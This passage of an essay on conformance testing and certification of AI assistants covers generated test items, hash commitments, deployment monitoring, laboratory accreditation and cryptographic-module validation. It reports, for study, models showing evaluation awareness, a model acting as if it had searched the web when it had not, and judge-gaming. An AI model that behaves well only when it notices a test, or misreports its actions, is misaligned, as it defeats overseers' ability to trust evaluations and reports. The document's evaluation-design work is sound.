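A standards body can publish a description of the population of conversations and a program that draws new ones from it for each test, so that it doesn't have to keep one set of questions secret for years. The developer then knows everything about the test except which conversations will come up.

The developer could still run the program a million times and train on the output. This is a problem if the program has 50 templates and only changes the names and addresses, because the assistant will learn the templates. But if the program varies the request, the wording, the tools, the length and the attack as widely as real customers and attackers do, training on a million conversations would be a fairly good way to teach the assistant the rule. Passing the tests would then be close to the same thing as conforming, much as it is for the server.

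Such a program is expensive to build, and some of its conversations will be faulty because nobody reads each one before the laboratory uses it. The body can have people review a random sample and publish the share of faulty items. The body also has to vary the test's format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the difference. A program that produced only chat questions would be a poor test of an agent that looks up orders.

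### Scheduled replacement

A body can also retire its items on a fixed date, publish them and start a new set. Developers can then practice on the retired items, and outsiders can look for faults in tests the body has already used to decide results. If they find many, the body may have to correct earlier verdicts, which is embarrassing but better than letting wrong ones stand.

Test sets have to be replaced often enough to keep up with developers. Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in eight months, so a set kept for five years, as many standards are between revisions, would probably be useless for most of that time. Writing a new set every few months requires a permanent staff and budget. Generated items are much cheaper to replace than handwritten ones, though the program that generates them will need revision as people find new kinds of attack.

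### Checks in deployment

Only data from real use can show whether the test population still resembles real use. The EU now checks this for cars. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry devices that record fuel use and distance, and the European Commission compares the readings with the official values. The latest data cover about 9.9 million vehicles, according to the European Environment Agency. National authorities must also test vehicles already on the road, according to a Commission report.

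Independent road testing of cars has been routine for much longer in the US than in Europe. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT, quoted in Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, was not surprised that the gap had grown much less in the US. The comparison suggests that independent testing may limit the gap, but American cars and official tests also differ from European ones in other ways.

Williams and colleagues tried a method partway between a test and a check in deployment. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those they measured after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories.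 In the simulation, models showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method sometimes makes large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. A simulation of a million conversations would also be unlikely to show a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

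Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase in a fault. However, a public collection can end up in the training data, like any other public test.

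A more basic problem with checks after release is that customers have already been exposed to any faults the checks find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A standard could require monitoring to begin with a small group of users, which would limit the harm but also make rare failures slower to appear.

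### How to commit to secret items

When a body keeps its test items secret, people have to trust that it doesn't swap them, perhaps for easier ones when it tests a developer it favours. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that particular trust. Before testing, the body publishes a value computed from the items, which doesn't reveal them but lets anyone check, once the items are released, that they weren't changed.

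The seal is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The body uses it as follows:

1. It puts each item and its expected result into a file, with a long random number.
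2. It publishes the hash of every file, with the date, before any testing starts.
3. It runs the tests while the files stay secret.
4. When it retires the set, it publishes the files. Anyone can hash them and compare the strings with the published ones.

Without the random number, a developer who suspected the wording of an item could hash its guess and see whether the string was on the list. Hashing the items separately lets the body reveal one disputed item and keep the others secret.

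The commitment proves that nobody changed the items after the date of publication, but not that the items were good or that the body chose them fairly before sealing them. With generated items, a further step can deal with unfair choice. The body commits to a secret number, and the developer registers the exact system it wants tested. Both then wait for a public number that neither controls, such as the result of a national lottery. The body hashes the two numbers together and uses the result to seed the program that draws the conversations.

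The body can't arrange an easy test this way because it didn't know the lottery result when it committed. The developer can't predict the test because it doesn't know the secret number. After the set is retired, the body reveals the number, and anyone can run the program and check that it produces the same conversations. This check requires a program that always gives the same output from the same start, and a language model may not. If it doesn't, the body can generate a large pool of items beforehand, commit to all of them, and let the lottery decide which to use.

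### What to publish and when

These remedies allow a committee to settle most of a suite early and in public:

| Part of the suite | When to publish | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and definitions | With the draft standard | People can find ambiguous wording while it is easy to change |
| Scenario population | With the draft standard | Critics can point out situations that are missing |
| Sampling rule | Before developers submit systems | Nobody can choose convenient items |
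| Scoring, including the rule on exploits | Before developers submit systems | Developers can dispute a verdict |
| Threshold and number of conversations | Before developers submit systems | Nobody can adjust the pass mark to the result |
| Practice items | With the draft standard, then regularly | Developers can try the test and report faults |
| Hashes of the secret items | Before testing | The body can later prove that it changed nothing |
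| Secret items and planted values | When the body retires them | Outsiders can check old verdicts |

Publishing the scoring carries some risk. A developer who has the judge's exact instructions could train an assistant until its answers satisfy the judge, and some of those answers might still leak information in wording that the judge misses. Keeping the instructions secret would be worse, since a developer who failed could not tell why. People already review a sample of passes, and they should catch some of these leaks.

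### Does this answer the objection?

Developers gain little from memorising old test items when the population of situations is broad and the laboratory draws new items for each test. If only the population and the rules are fixed in advance, a developer that prepares thoroughly learns which situations matter and what counts as a violation, and it has a strong reason to make its assistant behave well in all of them. The objection that developers will fit their products to any suite fixed in advance is therefore much weaker under these conditions.

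It still applies where the population leaves something out. Carmakers widened the gap between laboratory and road using only the public conditions of the test. Evaluation awareness is also unsolved, because GPT-5.2 recognised private tests as easily as public ones. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass a new secret set every month. Until tests are much harder to recognise, a pass on secret items needs support from data on real use.

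Refreshing the items can give one developer harder questions than another. If both sets are drawn at random from the same population, any difference in difficulty is due to chance, which the sampling plan already allows for. A new handwritten set may be easier or harder than the last by more than the plan allows for.

Examination boards repeat some old questions in each new paper to compare its difficulty with that of earlier papers. This works less well here. If assistants disclose data in one conversation in 1,000, then 500 repeated conversations will usually contain no disclosures and reveal nothing about difficulty. A laboratory could instead build an assistant that often discloses data, keep it unchanged, and run it on both the old and new sets. If it disclosed data in 20% of 3,000 old conversations and 26% of 3,000 new ones, the new set would clearly be harder, at least for an assistant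 that discloses data this often. The difference for a good assistant would remain uncertain, so it seems wise to publish the set number with each result and not to rank assistants tested on different sets.

Someone also has to hold the secret test items, and an employee could leak them. A hash commitment exposes tampering, but it can't detect a leak. The lottery draw helps, because a leak after the draw comes too late to change the registered system. Dividing the items between two organisations would also help. If an assistant passed one organisation's half easily and failed the other's, that would be good reason to suspect a leak.

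## What third parties need in order to check a claim

Suppose a developer announces that version 4.2 of its customer-service assistant has passed version 1.3 of a published suite for the customer-data rule. To check this, an outsider has to identify the exact system, get access to it, run the tests and review the results. If the developer wants a certificate, an independent body also has to decide whether to issue one, publish the decision, hear any appeal and arrange new tests when the assistant changes. A standards body can settle part of each step before anyone knows the result:

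| Step | Settled in advance | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the system | The details that the declaration must include | Whether customers get the same system |
| Obtain access | The accounts, logs and settings the laboratory needs | Whether the developer will provide them |
| Run the suite | The inputs, the number of conversations and the scoring | Whether the laboratory followed the plan and its harness worked |
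| Review the evidence | The records to keep | What to make of surprises, such as an assistant that mentions being tested |
| Decide | The pass mark | What to do about a serious fault that no test covers |
| Publish | The facts a certificate must state | How much detail about failures would help attackers |
| Hear appeals | The text that both sides can cite | Whether a borderline answer broke the rule |
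| Retest | The changes that end a certificate | Whether an unlisted change matters |

### Getting access to the right system

An AI developer usually runs its system on its own computers, so it could connect a testing laboratory to a more cautious version than customers get, by mistake or on purpose. A laboratory testing a coffee pot can avoid this problem by buying one from a shop, where other customers get the same product.

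With the developer's general permission, the laboratory could check as a customer, opening pairs of accounts under the same name and running some of the suite's conversations through the public website on days it chooses. Suppose it finds three disclosures in 200 of these conversations, after finding none in the official test. If the true rate were 0.1%, only about one in 900 such checks would find three or more. Either the public gets a different system or something about the official test made the assistant less likely to make such disclosures.

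A laboratory using an ordinary account can see only what the assistant tells the customer. It needs the log of the assistant's tool calls to find out whether the assistant sent someone's address to a delivery company, and the developer's settings to confirm which filters were on. The suite's documents should list the access the laboratory needs, so that the developer agrees to it before anyone knows the result.

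### The laboratory's duties

Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, to judge whether a laboratory is competent. The laboratory must be impartial, use trained staff and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test. It must verify that it can carry out standard methods properly and show that any method it modifies or develops suits its purpose. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test listed in the laboratory's scope, so accreditation for battery tests is not evidence that a laboratory can test chatbots.

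The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results. If it reports a pass or fail, it needs a "decision rule" for how that uncertainty affects the verdict. Suppose an assistant makes three disclosures in 5,000 conversations, a rate of 0.06%, and the limit is 0.1%. A laboratory that compares only these two numbers would pass the assistant, but one that requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit would fail it, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.155%. If the standard specifies a rule, the laboratory uses it. Otherwise, the laboratory agrees on one with its client, in this case the developer.

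ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories, where available and appropriate. There doesn't seem to be any published comparison in which several accredited laboratories tested the same AI system, so no one knows how well their verdicts would agree.

Comparing verdicts alone would be misleading. An assistant with a true disclosure rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of passing the 2,995-conversation test. If five flawless laboratories each tested it on their own sample of conversations, all five would reach the same verdict only about 28% of the time. A more informative comparison would give each laboratory the same 500 transcripts to judge, and then a frozen assistant that discloses data in about 5% of conversations. In 1,000 conversations, a laboratory should find between about 36 and 64 disclosures. One that reported 90 would almost certainly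 have a different harness or a stricter judge.

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers services such as electronic signatures, requires outside assessments but doesn't specify a scheme for them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that assessors therefore used different schemes, which affected the quality of their reports. The same could easily happen in AI if a law required an audit before anyone had agreed on the tests.

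### The certifier's duties

A test report covers what a laboratory observed, whereas a certificate is a decision that the product meets the requirements. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, a certification body may not design or sell the product it certifies, or advise the client on it. The people who review the evidence and make the decision must not have done the evaluation. The body must be able to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid. It must also have an appeals procedure, and appeals must be decided by people who had no part in the original decision.

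This separation matters most when a result is hard to interpret. Suppose the laboratory finds no disclosures in 2,995 conversations, but in 400 of them the assistant wrote that it was probably being tested. The assistant has met the pass mark, but the reviewer may reasonably doubt that it would behave as well with customers. Refusing the certificate for a reason that is not in the rules would be unfair to the developer, so the scheme should state in advance how many such remarks would make the result inconclusive.

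A useful certificate would include the details that any conformance claim needs, the number of attempts, and any requirements the laboratory did not test. Buyers of Ada compilers had to look for the untested requirements in the full validation reports. To appeal a result, the developer needs to see the conversations its assistant failed, even if they are secret.

The developer must tell the certifier about any change that could affect conformity. For an AI system, this could mean a message every week, so the scheme also needs a list of the changes that require a new test.

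### Cryptographic modules

The US and Canada have run this whole process since 1995 for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data and protects the keys. As NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains, independent accredited laboratories test each module against the FIPS 140-3 standard. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's submission and decide whether to validate the module. A certificate normally lasts five years. US federal agencies have a strong reason to insist on one, because the programme treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

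The programme has two distinct stages, the first of which tests the algorithms, the mathematical procedures that scramble the data. The vendor declares which algorithms and options its product supports, and software described in NIST's *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* generates test inputs for them and checks the product's answers. NIST publishes the software's code, but it gives a vendor little help in passing without implementing the algorithm correctly. According to *CAVP Testing*, a page from the testing laboratory ECSEC, this stage usually takes about a month and is much less demanding than the module test.

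The second step is to assess the module as a whole, and NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* makes the algorithm tests a prerequisite for it. The laboratory examines the module's documents and source code, tests its functions, and sends its evidence to the government reviewers with a signed letter recommending validation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the reviewers then return comments, the laboratory answers them and may have to run more tests, and both sides do a final review before NIST publishes the certificate.

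Modules are delayed at this review. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) write in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that testing and validation could take up to two years in recent years, which they attribute to limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, writes that a typical validation at the lowest security level takes about a year, of which only two to four months is testing.

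One module from Amazon Web Services had been on the public list for at least 377 days by June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It spent 329 of those days waiting for the review to start. The review took 25 days, and the exchange of comments took another 23. An Intel module in another sec-certs entry waited 250 of its 341 days. Two modules can't represent the whole programme, but they fit Lawlor's account.

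The queue seems to be getting shorter. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reported 285 modules in active review. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 on 30 November, though the two counts may not use the same definition. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*) and expected its certificate before the end of the year. More than six months later, SafeLogic and the reviewers were still resolving comments.

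Celi and colleagues want to remove some of this manual work. In their system, a server gives the laboratory a list of the evidence needed for its type of module and checks each submission for gaps before a reviewer sees it. They expect that some checks will still need a person, such as noticing that someone has submitted a network switch as a software module.

The lesson for AI is to automate tests that have definite answers and plan for a shortage of reviewers for the rest. Searching for planted order numbers resembles an algorithm test, while judging whether an assistant's whole setup protects customers resembles module review. If that review took a year, most developers would replace the model before it was certified.

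### Testing again after a change

Updates are a problem even for cryptographic modules. According to NIST, a patch can invalidate the tested configuration by changing the module or the environment it runs in. Users may then have to choose between a validated module with a known fault and a corrected one with no valid certificate. FedRAMP offers cloud companies a similar choice when their new module is still waiting for validation. They can start using it early or keep one whose certificate is now only historical, and they must record either choice as a risk.

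An AI safety scheme can avoid part of this problem because a laboratory can rerun an automated suite on each new version, with people reading only a small part of the results. Slower work, such as expert attack campaigns and reviews of the developer's records, could happen on a fixed schedule or after a major change. The certificate would then need a separate date for each type of check.

Frequent testing gives developers a way around a limit on retakes. If the scheme allows one attempt per version, a developer could change a few words in the standing instructions, call the result a new version and try again. The scheme could counter this by treating versions with only minor changes as the same system, or by publishing every failure beside the eventual pass.

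Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes ETSI TS 104 008, a specification for assessing AI systems repeatedly as they change. The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies, and turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check. Assessments run on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update or a shift in the data. Software compares logs, test results and other evidence with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The provider may review the results itself, or give an outside auditor access to the reports and evidence through a secure connection.

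ETSI presents TS 104 008 as a way to turn the AI Act's high-level requirements into criteria that people can assess. Its continuous checks would detect a fault that appeared in May much sooner than an audit planned for the following January. But the provider decides what number counts as "appropriate", and if it chooses a lenient threshold, the system can continuously report conformity. A common suite would add tests and limits that the provider did not choose, which TS 104 008 lacks.

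### A developer's own certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) give an example of a careful first-party claim. They used the catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes to assess software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was rebuilt from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They tested the rebuilt version, improved it, and then assessed it again.

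The first version chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time. Further tests showed that its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The software therefore gave all four emotions nearly equal probability for each face, which the accuracy figure had not shown.

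The improved version had an accuracy of 68.19%, against a minimum of 60%, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They published the code, so an outsider with the same images could check the accuracy figure. But they don't explain where the 60% minimum came from, and the software would have failed if the minimum had been 70%.

Other results are also open to dispute. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people over 70. Autischer and colleagues did not correct this because they could not find more training images and older people are not the installation's main audience. They say other uses would require a correction before certification, so the pass depends on where the software is used. They also count a rise in average confidence to 78.7% as an improvement. If that average covers the same images as the overall accuracy figure, the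 software is now about ten percentage points more confident than it should be.

The assessors covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions and, for lack of time, left out others that carried a similar risk. They disclose this and state that the result does not establish compliance with the AI Act. A company could still shorten the result to "certified for reliability and fairness", and a reader could not tell what was left out.

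### What assessors now sell

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies products and organisations as well as publishing standards, announced three assessments for AI products on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each one covers:

| BSI scheme | What BSI assesses | What the customer receives |
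|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data, under the AI Act's procedure | Preparation for legal certification, while BSI waits for official designation |
| Performance of language-model applications | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement |
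| Risk management for a product | How well the developer identifies and controls risks, based on NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

The language-model scheme comes closest to conformance testing. BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, which is the right system to test. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises "defined, measurable criteria", but its public description does not list them or give a pass mark. A customer may learn a lot from the report, but an outsider who hears that BSI has tested a chatbot can't tell how toxic an answer had to be to count against the product, or whether a competitor's product faced the same questions.

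BSI therefore gives a certificate and a mark to the product whose developer's risk management it examined, and a report to the chatbot whose answers it measured. It can cite published frameworks for risk management, but there are no agreed limits it can cite for a chatbot's answers.

DEKRA, a German testing company and one of BSI's several competitors, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for the same kinds of biometric system as BSI. Neither company had announced that it was officially designated under the AI Act when Biometric Update compared them, and accreditation alone doesn't allow a company to issue the certificates the Act requires.

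### What laws and policies ask of assessors

Under the AI Act, which has the most detailed rules, most providers of listed high-risk systems may assess themselves. A provider of biometric systems may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Until those standards exist, these providers must use a notified body, which has no harmonised standard to test against either.

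Under the Act, a notified body can see the data used for training and testing, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can access the model itself only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Certificates for these systems last up to four years. Changes that could affect compliance need the notified body's approval, and providers can appeal its decisions. None of these provisions specifies a test, a sample size or a pass mark.

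California lawmakers have proposed rules about who may assess AI rather than what to test. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Each body would have proposed its own way of controlling risk. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would help a buyer identify an auditor, but two enrolled auditors could still use different tests.

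In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The reported terms include no tests for the auditor to run, so an auditor could confirm that a company has a committee and follows its own rules without sending any prompts to the company's models.

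The UK has treated assessment mainly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in a British AI assurance market worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assessors made up only a small part of that market. The roadmap planned work on assessors' ethics, skills and access to information, but not a common test suite. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so it may no longer reflect current policy.

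These measures could produce many qualified auditors before they have anything definite to check. Auditors can do useful work in the meantime, especially on records and procedures. But lawmakers who want comparable verdicts on how models behave will need to cite a test suite, or name the body that must write one and set a deadline.

### Objections to third-party certification

Developers pay the laboratories that assess them, so a laboratory that fails too many products may lose business to a more lenient one. A fixed suite leaves less room for leniency, because the laboratory no longer chooses the questions or the pass mark. But it still decides which runs were invalid and how to judge borderline answers. The cryptographic programme deals with this by having government staff review the laboratory's work, which creates a long queue. A cheaper check would be for a second laboratory to judge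 a random sample of the transcripts again. The standards body could also collect the fee in advance and assign the laboratory by lot, so that the developer can't choose a lenient one. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest, though laboratories that depend on the industry as a whole would still have a reason not to offend it.

**Developers restrict access.** They may want to protect trade secrets, their customers' data or the details of their safeguards. These concerns are legitimate, but developers can address them without keeping assessors out. NIST's programme lets laboratory staff test a module at the vendor's site if the vendor requires it and all the documents are there. A laboratory testing AI systems could likewise read tool logs at the developer's site and take away only its findings. If a developer still refuses, even out of a sincere belief that its safeguards are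 too sensitive for any assessor to examine, no outsider can confirm its claim, and the certificate should list the requirement as untested.

The objection that a certificate creates false confidence may be the hardest to answer. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The figure, as reported, does not distinguish between kinds of validation, so many buyers might trust a certificate for risk management as much as one for thousands of test conversations without a failure.

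A precisely worded claim helps only the people who read it. In 2024, the cryptographic programme issued two-year interim certificates to shorten its queue, and atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* said they carried "reduced assurance" because the review was less rigorous. A buyer without specialist knowledge might notice only the shorter expiry date. An AI scheme could require companies to show the tested claim next to its mark wherever they display it, for example "Tested for disclosure of customer data, version 4.2, March 2027". Some buyers might still misunderstand the label, but it would be harder to mistake for a general approval than a logo alone.

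Assessment costs favour large firms. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certifying one cryptographic module can easily cost more than $200,000. If an AI assessment cost $200,000 and a developer had a new version assessed every quarter, it would pay $800,000 a year. That is 40% of revenue for a start-up earning $2 million a year, but a very small share for a large company.

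A public suite lowers costs for small developers because they can find and fix most faults before paying anyone. NIST charges no fee for its algorithm tests, although ABI Research says preparation, consultants and the laboratory can still cost a vendor more than $100,000. A scheme could rerun the automated tests for each version and reserve the expensive work for products that could do serious harm. Exempting small firms from the pass mark would be a mistake, because a customer whose address leaks suffers the same harm whatever the size of the company.

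Large companies can gain control of a conformance test suite because they can afford to send engineers to committee meetings. The industry partners in Celi and colleagues' project include Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft, alongside testing laboratories. Without such companies' expertise, a project would probably produce something unusable. But large companies may write requirements around their own products, perhaps by demanding a log format that only their software produces.

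Before adopting a suite, a committee could run it on systems from small developers and on models that anyone can download. If a system that protects data well fails because it works in an unusual way, the committee has probably required a particular design when it should have required only the result. Customers, researchers and people affected by AI decisions also need seats on the committee and, in many cases, money to attend. Incumbents would still have the most influence, but others could at least see how they had used it.

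### Which claims an outsider can check

Anyone with an account can check a claim about specific behaviour by rerunning the suite. For example, the claim might be that the assistant refuses a listed request, or that it discloses data in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations drawn from a published population. To check the second claim, the outsider should draw fresh conversations from that population. If the developer withdraws the tested version a month after the test, nobody can confirm or refute the result, so the scheme should require the developer to keep each certified version available to laboratories until the certificate expires.

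Some claims need access to the developer's records or its internal settings:

- that the system on sale has the same filters and instructions as the one tested
- that the assistant sent no customer data to outside tools
- that the developer did not train the model on the secret items
- that the developer published every failed attempt
- that staff investigated each reported incident within the time the standard allows

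A suite can supply part of the evidence for a few of these, but an assessor who wants to know what the company did will have to read its logs and interview its staff.

A test suite cannot determine whether a system is safe in general, whether one disclosure in 1,000 conversations is acceptable, or whether a hiring tool's benefits justify its errors. It also cannot establish that no attacker will find a new method, or that a model that recognises tests will behave as well when it is not being tested. An assessor can offer an informed opinion on such questions, and a regulator may have to decide some of them, but a certificate that covered them would present somebody's judgement as a test result.
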